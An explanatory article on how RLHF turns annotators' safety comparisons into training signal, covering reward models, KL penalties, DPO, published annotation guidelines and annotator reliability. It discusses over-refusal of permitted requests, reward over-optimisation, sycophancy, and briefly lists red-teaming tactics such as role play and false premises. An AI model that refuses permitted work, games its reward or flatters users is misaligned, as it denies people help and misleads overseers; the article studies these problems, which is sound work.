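# Safety preferences in RLHF: what annotators are told to prefer, and how reward models and direct optimisation use their choices

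## How a choice between two replies becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Chatbot developers use it late in training, after the model has been trained on a very large body of text, to shape things like its tone, how much it explains and which requests it refuses. Most of the judgements are comparisons. An annotator, someone the developer pays to compare or rate replies, reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply together form a preference pair. Safety preferences are the pairs in which the annotator's choice is based on harm, and chatbots learn from them part of how to respond on subjects such as drugs, weapons and self-harm.

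Before developers used the method on chatbots, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, whose training method later developers copied. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version, for which annotators made tens of thousands of comparisons specifically about harm.

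### Why developers collect comparisons at all

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. After this stage alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes prompting Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

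Next-token prediction trains a model to favour likely text, whether or not it is safe. On a web forum, a question about chemicals might be followed by a careful warning, a joke or terrible advice. Ouyang and colleagues call this training objective misaligned with what developers want, which is a model that follows instructions helpfully and safely.

It is hard to write a program that scores replies for safety. Christiano and colleagues illustrated the general problem with the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An engineer can write a simple formula that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often maximise the formula without doing what the engineer wanted. Safety formulas can fail in the same way. A program that deducts points for the names of toxic substances penalises the warning on a bottle of bleach, and one that awards points for refusing can give full marks to a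 model that refuses everything. Yet most people who read a reply can tell whether something is wrong with it. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful in this situation, where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize".

Developers also ask people to write ideal answers, but judging is easier than writing, and a comparison, unlike a written answer, shows the model something to avoid as well as something to imitate. People could instead score each reply on a scale, but Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what they preferred. Their contractors read a task description of a sentence or two, then compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. Judging a reply about chemistry takes more time and requires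 much longer instructions.

### From a prompt to a changed model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners they must never mix, and the model produces four candidate replies (invented here for illustration):

- Reply A names the dangerous combinations, such as bleach with ammonia or bleach with an acidic cleaner, and explains that they give off toxic gas.
- Reply B refuses in one line.
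- Reply C refuses and scolds the user for asking.
- Reply D answers as though the user wanted to make the gas.

The question is sensible, and any reasonable developer's policy would permit an answer. But it shares most of its vocabulary with a request for poison gas, which makes it a borderline prompt, meaning a permitted request that resembles a forbidden one in words or topic. A model that gives reply B or C is over-refusing, because it declines a request that its developer's own policy allows.

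The replies come from a model that has already had some training on written answers. For InstructGPT, this first round used about 13,000 prompts. Annotators then ranked four to nine replies to each of another 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to make pairs, since an annotator who puts four replies in order has produced six pairs.

The pair records the prompt, the two replies and the winner, but not the annotator's reasons or, usually, the strength of the preference. Bai and colleagues let annotators indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, then discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A choice of A over D, which might keep someone out of hospital, therefore counts the same as a choice of B over C, which is mostly about politeness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hidden intensity as the main drawback of pairwise comparisons, which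 are attractive for their simplicity.

As Lambert points out, "chosen" means better than the alternative on the screen, not necessarily good. An annotator who sees only B and C will pick B, and the resulting pair favours a polite refusal over a rude one but gives no evidence in favour of A. So the replies the developer shows annotators limit what the annotators can teach.

Developers commonly use these choices in one of two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model and adjust it until chosen replies tend to score higher than rejected ones. They need it because the next stage requires far more judgements than people can supply. Christiano and colleagues considered direct human scoring prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.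 With a reward model, their annotators had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's scores to train the language model, known as the policy. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more probable. For this stage OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels. Annotators preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

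The reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from. A policy trained hard enough to raise its score will produce replies that score well for bad reasons. Developers call this over-optimisation, which means pushing a reward score so high that it stops tracking what people wanted. The usual defence is to keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, called the reference model, and to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. This is called a KL penalty, after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring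 answers.

Suppose the reward model overrates a stock paragraph of warnings, giving it 5 and reply A 4. The reference model would almost never have written the stock paragraph, so that paragraph gets a penalty of 2, while A gets 0.5. Subtracting the penalties leaves A with 3.5 and the stock paragraph with 3. A much lighter penalty would leave the stock paragraph ahead, while a very heavy one would keep the policy close to its starting point, whatever the annotators chose.

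The second route is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For each pair, training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model, and makes the largest adjustments where the policy currently ranks the two the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under the standard mathematical model of how people choose, DPO optimises the same objective as the first route, reward minus KL penalty. In the basic version of DPO the policy learns from a fixed set of replies, whereas in reinforcement learning it keeps writing new ones and the reward model has to score them, including kinds of reply that no annotator saw.

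Developers usually repeat whichever route they use. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies about once a week and had annotators compare replies from the new policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same practice in production systems, where developers revise the safety policies and test prompts as well as the data.

### Why "pick the safer reply" is not enough

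If the developer shows annotators the four replies about cleaners and tells them only to pick the safer one, they will reject D in every comparison. But the instruction doesn't settle the choice between A and B, and two annotators can both follow it and still disagree. One reasons that a person who gets reply B may mix the two cleaners, so A is safer. The other reasons that B is safer, because a list of combinations that produce toxic gas also tells people how to produce it, while a one-line refusal hurts nobody.

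Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first had annotators rate whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a reply contained violent or sexual content or denigrated a protected class. Annotators can answer these more consistently, but the questions don't help them choose between A and B, which would both pass.

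Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds the same vagueness in OpenAI's general instruction to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator cannot tell from this whether to apply company policy, their own idea of harm or the community's. Coyne expects annotators to differ in which they apply, so that the reward model would learn a mixture of all three, and suspects that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. In the cleaners case, an even split would give A and B roughly equal scores. A modest majority for B would be worse, because the model being trained would then get more reward for refusing than for giving a warning that could prevent a poisoning. Only instructions that state how to count the harm of leaving someone uninformed can rule this out.

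### Three meanings of a safety preference

Part of the trouble is that people use "safety preference" for the answers to three different questions.

One question is which of two replies is less harmful. Usefulness doesn't count here, so B can beat A, and B and C are about level unless a scolding counts as harm. Bai and colleagues asked annotators to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then pick the *more* harmful of two replies, and they treated the other reply as preferred. They kept these comparisons separate from a second set about helpfulness. The first batch had 42,000 comparisons about harm and 44,000 about helpfulness. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance at predicting choices in the other, but training on a mixture of both largely fixed this.

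A different question is whether a reply breaks a policy. Annotators judge each reply separately and label it safe or unsafe, without ranking it against the others. D fails, A and B pass, and C passes if the policy has no rule about tone. Two annotators with opposite views on risk can still agree on what a rule forbids, and under Coyne's sample wording, "Which best fits company policy?", they are meant to put their own views aside. However, rules never cover every case, and three of the four replies are now tied. If a developer turns these labels into preference pairs by matching safe replies with unsafe ones, B beats D just as A does.

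Finally, the annotator chooses the best reply overall, given both safety and usefulness. Here A wins comfortably, but in general how much risk an annotator should accept for a more useful reply depends on their instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, which it said was what it really cared about. Both orders favour A on the cleaners question. If the user had plainly wanted the gas, D could have won under the training instructions and lost under the evaluation instructions.

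All of these answers can end up in the same file as pairs of chosen and rejected replies, and a reward model trained on that file cannot distinguish which question the annotator was answering in each pair. Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing the process for each one. That seems right given the cleaners example, although someone then has to decide how to combine the dimensions.

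### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

In 2022 human choices were almost the only usable source of this signal. Developers now have two others. One is grader models, which are language models that judge replies against written rules in place of an annotator. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a model's at less than a cent. The other is long specifications of how a model should behave, which developers write and train models to follow. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics (checklists of what a good answer must contain) as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where a computer cannot simply check the answer.

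People still provide some of the feedback. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document it published alongside the model) that it pays crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and also trains the model towards a written constitution. OpenAI lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6, a broad description that could include comparisons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes human feedback as the main basis for making models helpful and harmless, but calls it a flawed proxy for good behaviour. The big laboratories do not publish how much of their preference data comes from people. Lambert reports that the industry treats its human data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that this data still provides something the cheap labels do not.

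He offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model labels are less noisy but more systematically biased. If a grader model mistakes reply A for a recipe, it will probably make the same mistake on every similar prompt, whereas a group of annotators would disagree with one another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety training and testing fail, notes that feedback from models reduces the annotation work without removing the human choices. Someone at the developer still has to write down that A is better than B, and why.

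## What the written instructions tell annotators to prefer

Developers tell annotators what to prefer in written instructions, and for a handful of projects at least part of the text is public. In 2022, OpenAI published some of its instructions for InstructGPT, and Anthropic published some of those for its helpful-and-harmless data. Meta described its guidelines for Llama 2-Chat, an openly released chatbot, in 2023. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, has the most detailed text and prints the documents that its annotators worked from.

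All four teams wanted a safer model, but their instructions would sometimes have required annotators to prefer different replies from the same pair. The resulting data files look much alike despite this difference.

### The question on the screen

Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to judge overall quality. Annotators read a request and several outputs, scored each output from 1 to 7, answered a list of yes/no questions about it, then ranked all the outputs from best to worst. They had to consider whether the outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, so harm was one of three criteria for a single ranking.

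Anthropic collected its comparisons about harm through red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. After each turn, annotators picked the *more harmful* reply, and Anthropic treated the other as preferred. The conversation continued from the reply they had picked, so a good attacker made it steadily more harmful. In the separate helpfulness task, annotators picked the more helpful and honest reply.

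Training was only part of the reason for asking annotators to choose the worse reply, which is an odd way to collect examples of good behaviour. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that a model can answer the same message differently each time, so showing two replies doubled an attacker's chances of catching a bad one. Each choice also produced a labelled pair. Bai and colleagues add that they wanted people to be able to trick the models fully, for other research on harmfulness.

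Bai and colleagues came to think that asking annotators to pick the worse of two replies had made training harder. A model trained mostly on such choices learns what to avoid but very little about how to answer a harmful request well, and early models overreacted to anything sensitive. They advise other developers to have annotators pick the better reply instead.

In early versions of the experiment, annotators had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful reply. Some found this confusing, and it often led to errors in the data. For example, an annotator might spend ten minutes persuading a chatbot to plan a robbery, finally succeed, and then have to choose the reply in which the attempt failed.

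Meta's annotators for Llama 2-Chat wrote prompts they thought would draw out unsafe behaviour, then picked the safest reply according to a set of guidelines. The guidelines probably helped, since Anthropic's annotators had to rely mostly on their own intuitions.

Ji and colleagues avoided the conflict by having annotators judge replies without writing the adversarial questions. They took opening questions from existing red-team data, including the conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had released, and had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer each question several times. The annotators then ranked each set of replies twice, once for safety and once for helpfulness.

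For Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, DeepMind broke good behaviour down into separate rules in plain language and asked annotators about each rule individually. An annotator can decide whether a reply contains a threat without deciding what counts as harm in general. OpenAI later used a grader model to make this kind of check in its rule-based rewards.

Some instructions leave safety out entirely. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) had annotators move a slider from 1 to 8 towards whichever reply they personally found more useful. He took the text partly from OpenAI's public InstructGPT guidelines but kept only the helpfulness criterion. That is fine for a dataset about helpfulness, but a developer who adds such pairs to a general training mix also adds a rule under which annotators can mark a detailed answer to a dangerous question as the better reply.

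### What counts as harm

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT broadly defined a harmless output as one that did not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, damage to property or the environment, or harm to institutions and resources that human wellbeing depends on. The more concrete examples of harm beneath this definition included denigrating groups of people, promoting violence, giving bad real-world advice and promoting illegal activity. Sexual or violent content counted against an output only if the user hadn't asked for it.

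The word "cause" makes the definition hard to apply, because annotators have to guess what happens after someone reads the reply. The "potentially harmful" rating, which OpenAI dropped, had the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of toxic text, which does harm when a public chatbot produces it but can be useful as training data for a toxicity detector. Their annotators often couldn't tell how the text would be used, because many of the prompts came from an interface for trying out the models rather than from finished products.

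Most of the narrower yes/no questions that replaced the rating concern things an annotator can see in the text, such as whether the output expresses a moral judgement, fails to discourage violence or self-harm, or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. One question, whether the output gives harmful advice, still requires guessing, as the rating did. On ordinary customer prompts, annotators answered yes to the harm questions, apart from the customer-assistant one, so rarely that OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between its models.

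OpenAI used a tighter rule in a separate test of toxicity, for which annotators judged continuations of sentences that were sometimes offensive to begin with. Toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. If all the continuations were plausible, the less toxic one had to rank higher, even if it read slightly less naturally. Two annotators could hardly disagree about what that asks of them. (The same page is less careful elsewhere: it gives a scale of 0 to 2 for how well a continuation fits, then defines the scores 1, 4 and 7.)

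Anthropic did not define harm for its annotators. Ganguli and colleagues called it a complex and subjective concept, and relied on the attackers to decide for themselves which response in each pair was more harmful. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller dataset that had been checked more thoroughly.

Anthropic did send some guidance to a select group of about 30 workers. The message gave ideas for tricking the model, such as thanking it for bank-robbery advice it had never given, and suggested counting confident but inaccurate answers as harmful. But the people who mainly did red-team tasks were in a different group, so annotators contributing to the same dataset may well have had different ideas of harm.

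Meta gave its annotators three broad risk categories. One covered crimes such as terrorism and theft, another covered hateful or harmful activities, including discrimination, self-harm and eating disorders, and the third covered unqualified advice on medical, financial or legal matters, which can include a careless investment tip. Annotators also worked from a list of attack styles, including false premises, misspellings, role play and languages other than English, so that they would vary the wording of their prompts as well as the topic.

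Ji and colleagues defined harm in the most detail, with 14 categories ranging from hate speech to child abuse. Annotators labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They judged the question and answer together, because a good answer can remove the danger in a bad question. For example, if a user makes an antisemitic remark, the exchange is unsafe if the model agrees but safe if it rebuts the remark.

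Much of the document consists of examples like this, and some of the boundaries are surprising. An answer fails if it tells a user that it is safe to eat 4,000 mg of salt, but a completely wrong account of what happened on 6 January 2021 passes because the error doesn't concern safety, law or morality. Anthropic's select workers could have marked that same account as harmful if they followed the message about confident inaccuracy.

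Lists this specific also contain their writers' social and political judgements. Encouraging users to join demonstrations appears in the same category as arson and street shootings. Opinions about the US president or the Chinese government count as controversial topics, on which a safe reply must stay neutral. A developer in another country would probably make some of these judgements differently. Anthropic's approach leaves each annotator to make them privately, so there are no written ones to object to.

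### When the safer reply is less useful

OpenAI put helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training labels because doing otherwise would have required deciding what a model should refuse. Ouyang and colleagues thought developers would probably want to set refusals separately for each application, since some applications are riskier than others. They also worried that a model might learn to refuse innocent requests.

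The instructions printed in the paper are for the final evaluations, and they reverse the order of priority that annotators used when labelling the training data.

In those evaluations annotators usually had to rate the more truthful and harmless output higher. They could make an exception if all of the following held:

- the other output was much more helpful
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless
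- the task did not seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as medical advice, therapy or loan applications

If two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators were to rank the one more likely to hurt the end user lower, or call a tie if they couldn't tell which one that was. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that annotators ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant. The words "much" and "slightly" in the instructions leave plenty of room for disagreement, but annotators at least had a rule for trading one quality against another.

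Anthropic's annotators had no equivalent rule for weighing helpfulness against harm, because in principle they never had to. They judged the two in separate tasks, and the balance depended on how much data from each went into training. However, in the longer instructions for the helpfulness task, Anthropic wrote that the AI should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and should politely refuse if someone asked for help with something highly inappropriate. So annotators presumably chose refusals in some of the helpfulness pairs.

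Meta also collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with guidelines for each. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful but unsafe, and in the safety comparisons annotators were supposed to choose the safer reply. When annotators wrote example answers, Meta told them to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness on any prompt that might lead to a problematic reply.

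Peking University's instructions separated safety from helpfulness even more strictly. In the safety ranking, every reply labelled safe had to come above every reply labelled unsafe. In the helpfulness ranking, annotators ignored law and morality, so if a user asked for a crime plan, the more detailed and workable reply ranked higher. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the same scheme in *Safe RLHF* and give the example of a user who wants to become a serial killer. One reply declines, and the other starts explaining the planning involved. The refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, and the other reply ranks higher for helpfulness. Annotators never say which matters more, and the researchers leave that balance to the training algorithm.

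Dai and colleagues learned from their annotation team that people might struggle with the artificial separation of helpfulness from harmlessness, which can mean calling advice on murder "helpful". To help annotators, the researchers wrote two guides, one of them full of examples.

Ji and colleagues also had trouble with a simpler procedure. For the first two weeks, their annotators judged safety and ranked the replies in a single pass. Much of the ranking data was unusable because researchers and annotators disagreed about whether a harmless answer also had to be correct, and about how a chatbot should handle marijuana legalisation or gun control. The researchers then moved the safety judgement into a separate first stage and broke it into the 14 categories, and agreement improved.

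The 2023 guidelines also covered how safe a refusal is, which the 2022 ones had mostly left to annotators. Ji and colleagues compare a bare refusal to a non-stick pan. They told annotators that it is safe, but that a reply with more advice, facts or legal guidance is safer. Meta said a good reply should first deal with any immediate safety concern, then explain the risks, then give further information if possible. Under both Meta's guidelines and those of Ji and colleagues, annotators should prefer a careful answer to a bare refusal because it is safer, even before they consider usefulness. For questions like the one about cleaners, this is probably the most important difference between the 2022 and 2023 guidelines.

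### What the annotator can record

An annotator's judgement can reach the reward model only if the form can record it. OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark outputs of similar quality as ties, then dropped the ties before training. In its helpfulness task, Anthropic asked annotators to choose a button near the middle when two replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems, so as not to teach the model bad behaviour. It then discarded the weakest preferences. Discarding these keeps meaningless labels out of the training data, but it also leaves out the judgement that both replies were bad.

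Meta made its annotators choose. They marked the preferred reply as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered being unsure). In the safety comparisons they also recorded whether each reply was safe, and Meta sorted the pairs into three bins:

- only the preferred reply was safe (18%)
- both replies were safe (47%)
- both replies were unsafe (35%)

In more than a third of these pairs, then, the chosen reply was itself unsafe and had won only because the other was worse.

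In a fourth possible case, the annotator prefers an unsafe reply to a safe one. Meta excluded all such pairs because it believed that people would prefer the safer reply. The exclusion removes careless errors, but it also removes every case in which an annotator thought that a reply broke the guidelines and was still the better one. Those pairs could have shown Meta that a guideline was too strict.

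How often a safety label separates two replies depends heavily on the model that writes them. Dai and colleagues collected pairs in three rounds, using a newer version of their model each time:

| Pairs in which | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| both replies were safe | 41% | 83% |
| only one reply was safe | 15% | 11% |
| both replies were unsafe | 44% | 6% |

The mix of prompts also changed between rounds, so the model doesn't account for the whole shift. Still, by the third round most comparisons were between two safe replies. Both get the same safety label, so what the model learns from them depends on which one annotators prefer. A rule about refusals then matters much more than a longer list of forbidden topics.

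On the Peking University form, which recorded the most information, annotators gave a safety label, two rankings, and their confidence on a scale from 0 to 3. They could also flag a first-stage safety label they thought was wrong.

Researchers differ in which reply of a harmlessness pair they mark as the winner. Dai and colleagues use the safety rankings to train a cost model, a reward model that scores harm, so a higher score is worse. In their notation the "winning" reply is therefore the more harmful one. Anthropic asked annotators for the more harmful reply but stored the other one as preferred. Anyone who combines data from both conventions has to flip one set first, or the model will learn the wrong preferences from part of the data.

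### The cleaners question under four designs

In the household cleaners example, reply A gives the warning, B refuses in one line, C refuses and scolds, and D helps make the gas. The table shows the label each set of instructions would most plausibly produce for two of the possible pairs. These labels are illustrations, not real annotations.

| Instructions | A against B | B against D |
|---|---|---|
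| InstructGPT, training order | A preferred | D probably preferred |
| InstructGPT, evaluation order | A preferred | B preferred |
| Anthropic, red-team task | B probably preferred | B preferred |
| Llama 2-Chat, safety task | A preferred, both safe | B preferred, only B safe |
| BeaverTails, safety ranking | A preferred, both safe | B preferred, only B safe |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness ranking | A preferred | D probably preferred |

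**InstructGPT.** If annotators put helpfulness first, A wins easily and D probably beats B, since even a reply with the wrong purpose tells the user which products react. If they put harmlessness first, D ranks last. A should still beat B, even for an annotator who finds A slightly risky, because the instructions make an exception for a reply that is much more helpful and only slightly less harmless. The exception doesn't cover high-stakes questions, so B could win if the annotator considers a question about toxic gas high-stakes, unless they also count the danger of leaving the user without a warning. The yes/no answers would record that D gives harmful advice and C expresses a moral judgement, but the preference pairs come from the ranking.

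**Anthropic.** The red-team annotator chooses the more harmful of A and B. A lists products that give off toxic gas when combined, while B contains no information. An annotator who has been looking for harmful output will probably choose A, so B is recorded as the preferred reply. In the helpfulness task, the same person would pick A as the more helpful reply. Anthropic could therefore train on opposite labels for the same pair, even though the annotator followed the instructions both times. B would probably be preferred to C, which is obnoxious, but Anthropic discards the pair if the annotator marks only the weakest preference.

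**Llama 2-Chat.** A is close to Meta's description of a good reply because it addresses the danger and explains it, so it should beat B if both are labelled safe. Suppose a cautious annotator labels A unsafe because it names the ingredients of a toxic gas. If they still prefer A, Meta discards the pair. If they prefer B, Meta keeps the pair as an example of a safe reply beating an unsafe one. Meta therefore keeps the mistaken label only when the annotator also prefers the refusal, and discards the preferences that would have corrected it.

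Under the BeaverTails instructions, annotators should label A, B and C safe and D unsafe. An annotator who goes by keywords might mark A unsafe, because the document lists hydrochloric acid among controlled chemicals and some toilet cleaners contain it. The instruction to read question and answer together should prevent this. The safety ranking is A, B, C, D, with A first because it gives advice. The helpfulness ranking is more likely A, D, B, C, which moves D ahead of B and C. The form records both rankings, so the annotator doesn't have to choose between them.

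### Instructions in 2025 and 2026

The instructions described so far are all at least two years old, and most are older. A more recent set was leaked. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the news site 404 Media, describes internal guides for the contractors who review ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI is hiring hundreds of these contractors, who work on real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation attached.

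The contractor reads the prompt, summarises what they believe the user is asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. InstructGPT's annotators also had to infer what the user wanted, but here the contractor writes the inference down. If they prefer D because they think the user wants to make the gas, their summary will show it. The critiques could also record the reasons for a rating, which an ordinary preference pair leaves out.

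Reviewers sometimes see a summary of the user's past ChatGPT activity, which can include where the user may live. This might reduce the guesswork about how someone will use a reply, which led OpenAI to drop its "potentially harmful" rating. Showing reviewers the summary also seriously intrudes on users who don't expect a stranger to read their conversations. Cox reports that OpenAI removes usernames and filters out personal information before reviewers see the prompts, but acknowledges that some sensitive details get through.

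The standard for an excellent reply mostly concerns quality. The reply should reflect what the user meant, give accurate help, and be clear, natural and "appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users or agree with whatever they believe).

Instructions to reward warmth and penalise flattery overlap with safety, even though they can look like matters of style. Several lawsuits allege that the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. A warm reply to someone in distress may be exactly right or may encourage a dangerous belief, so a reviewer who rates it is making a safety judgement, even if it isn't labelled as one on the form.

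For more obvious dangers, one guide tells reviewers to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns", as well as tasks that contain personal information. InstructGPT's annotators instead weighed harm against usefulness in their own rankings. Escalating difficult cases makes sense if the person who receives them has more expertise, but it is risky for borderline prompts. A nervous reviewer might escalate the question about cleaners because it mentions toxic gas, and their ratings would then lack an ordinary, safe example of the model answering it well.

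These guides describe work on the general quality of ChatGPT's replies, so they don't cover OpenAI's whole approach to safety annotation. Cox distinguishes this work from the company's review of chats in which users seem to be planning to hurt others. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Developers publish very little about what they currently ask annotators to do. OpenAI's guides were internal documents, and the 2026 system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic describe the human contribution only in general terms. For example, Anthropic says it pays crowd workers for "preference selection", but that doesn't tell an outsider which reply they are supposed to select. Public specifications of model behaviour help more, but they describe the behaviour a developer wants, not the question annotators are asked. Without that question and the definition of harm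 behind it, an outsider who finds a pair with B ranked above A can't tell whether the annotator made a mistake or followed the instructions.

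## Who the annotators are and how reliable their labels are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs, wrote replies to delicate prompts and listed the cultural groups or topics for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for roughly 75% agreement. They asked about cultural groups because OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group and wanted a team that could spot many kinds of offence.

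Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%, so most of the respondents were not American, though they were judging harm for an American company.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic invited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that about 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. They read samples of those workers' conversations and kept the good writers, guessing that they would also judge well. They banned a few workers for very poor data but never filtered anyone by label quality. If the same share held for Anthropic's first 86,000 comparisons, those 20 people made more than 3,000 each, so one person's unusual idea of harm could affect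 a lot of training data.

### What an agreement rate measures

Researchers usually check labels by showing two people the same pair of replies and counting how often they choose the same one. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A held-out group, which OpenAI hired from the same companies without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic researchers judged about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, which Bai and colleagues called poor.

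Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for coin-tossers and 1 for people who always agree. With chance at 50%, the three rates become about 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26. (If a tie counts as a third possible answer, chance is lower and kappa higher.)

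OpenAI compared annotators with one another, while Anthropic compared them with researchers, on different data, so the gap between the companies doesn't prove that OpenAI had better annotators. Anthropic's sample of 320 also has a margin of error of about five points either way, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unrepresentative. Neither figure measures agreement on safety alone, because OpenAI's covers overall preferences, mostly on ordinary customer requests, and Anthropic's comes from a test set that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness.

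Even a precise agreement rate doesn't reveal why people disagree. Agreement of 73% could arise in at least three ways (the numbers are illustrations):

- Every pair has a better reply, and each annotator independently finds it 84% of the time.
- On 46% of pairs the answer is obvious, and on the rest everyone guesses.
- On 46% of pairs the answer is obvious, and on the rest annotators split into two equal camps with settled, opposite views.

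If annotators make independent mistakes, the developer should collect more votes, since a majority of five such annotators would be right about 97% of the time. On pairs where annotators are guessing, more votes would only average random choices. If annotators are split into two camps, more votes would only measure the size of each camp more precisely.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. They could have found this out by clicking the links, but Bai and colleagues hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. When two annotators both prefer a reply because of a fake link, their shared mistake raises the agreement rate.

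Annotators disagree mainly because of carelessness, unclear instructions, lack of expertise and real differences in values. These causes need different remedies, but an agreement rate doesn't distinguish between them.

### Carelessness and cheating

A Google-led project provides a rare count of careless annotators. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US each judge the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke the bot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 annotators (about 15%) for low-quality work. Some had finished suspiciously fast, and others had given every conversation the same label. Someone who sincerely thinks that chatbots can't hurt anyone would do the same, so the filter may also have removed a few real opinions.

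Contractors can also avoid the work by using AI to do it. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people, according to an internal document. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted doing it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employs some of these contractors, told Cox that it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

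Catching annotators who use chatbots to do their work is mostly guesswork. Contractors who review others' work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. OpenAI's project rules ban AI detectors as unreliable and forbid reviewers to tell the person under review what gave them away. These signs help with written critiques, but if a contractor asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and then clicks a button, the only clue may be the time taken.

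An agreement check would probably miss this too. Contractors who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, so their labels can look more reliable than honest ones. The developer then pays human rates for labels that come from a model and carry its systematic biases.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted it mattered much, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The effect depends on how many others do the same. Suppose honest annotators find the better reply 84% of the time. If one annotator in ten chooses at random, the share of correct labels falls to about 81%. If that annotator instead aims for the worse reply with the same skill, only 16% of their labels are correct, and the overall share falls to about 77%. Cox's interviews show that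 both practices happen, but nobody has published how often.

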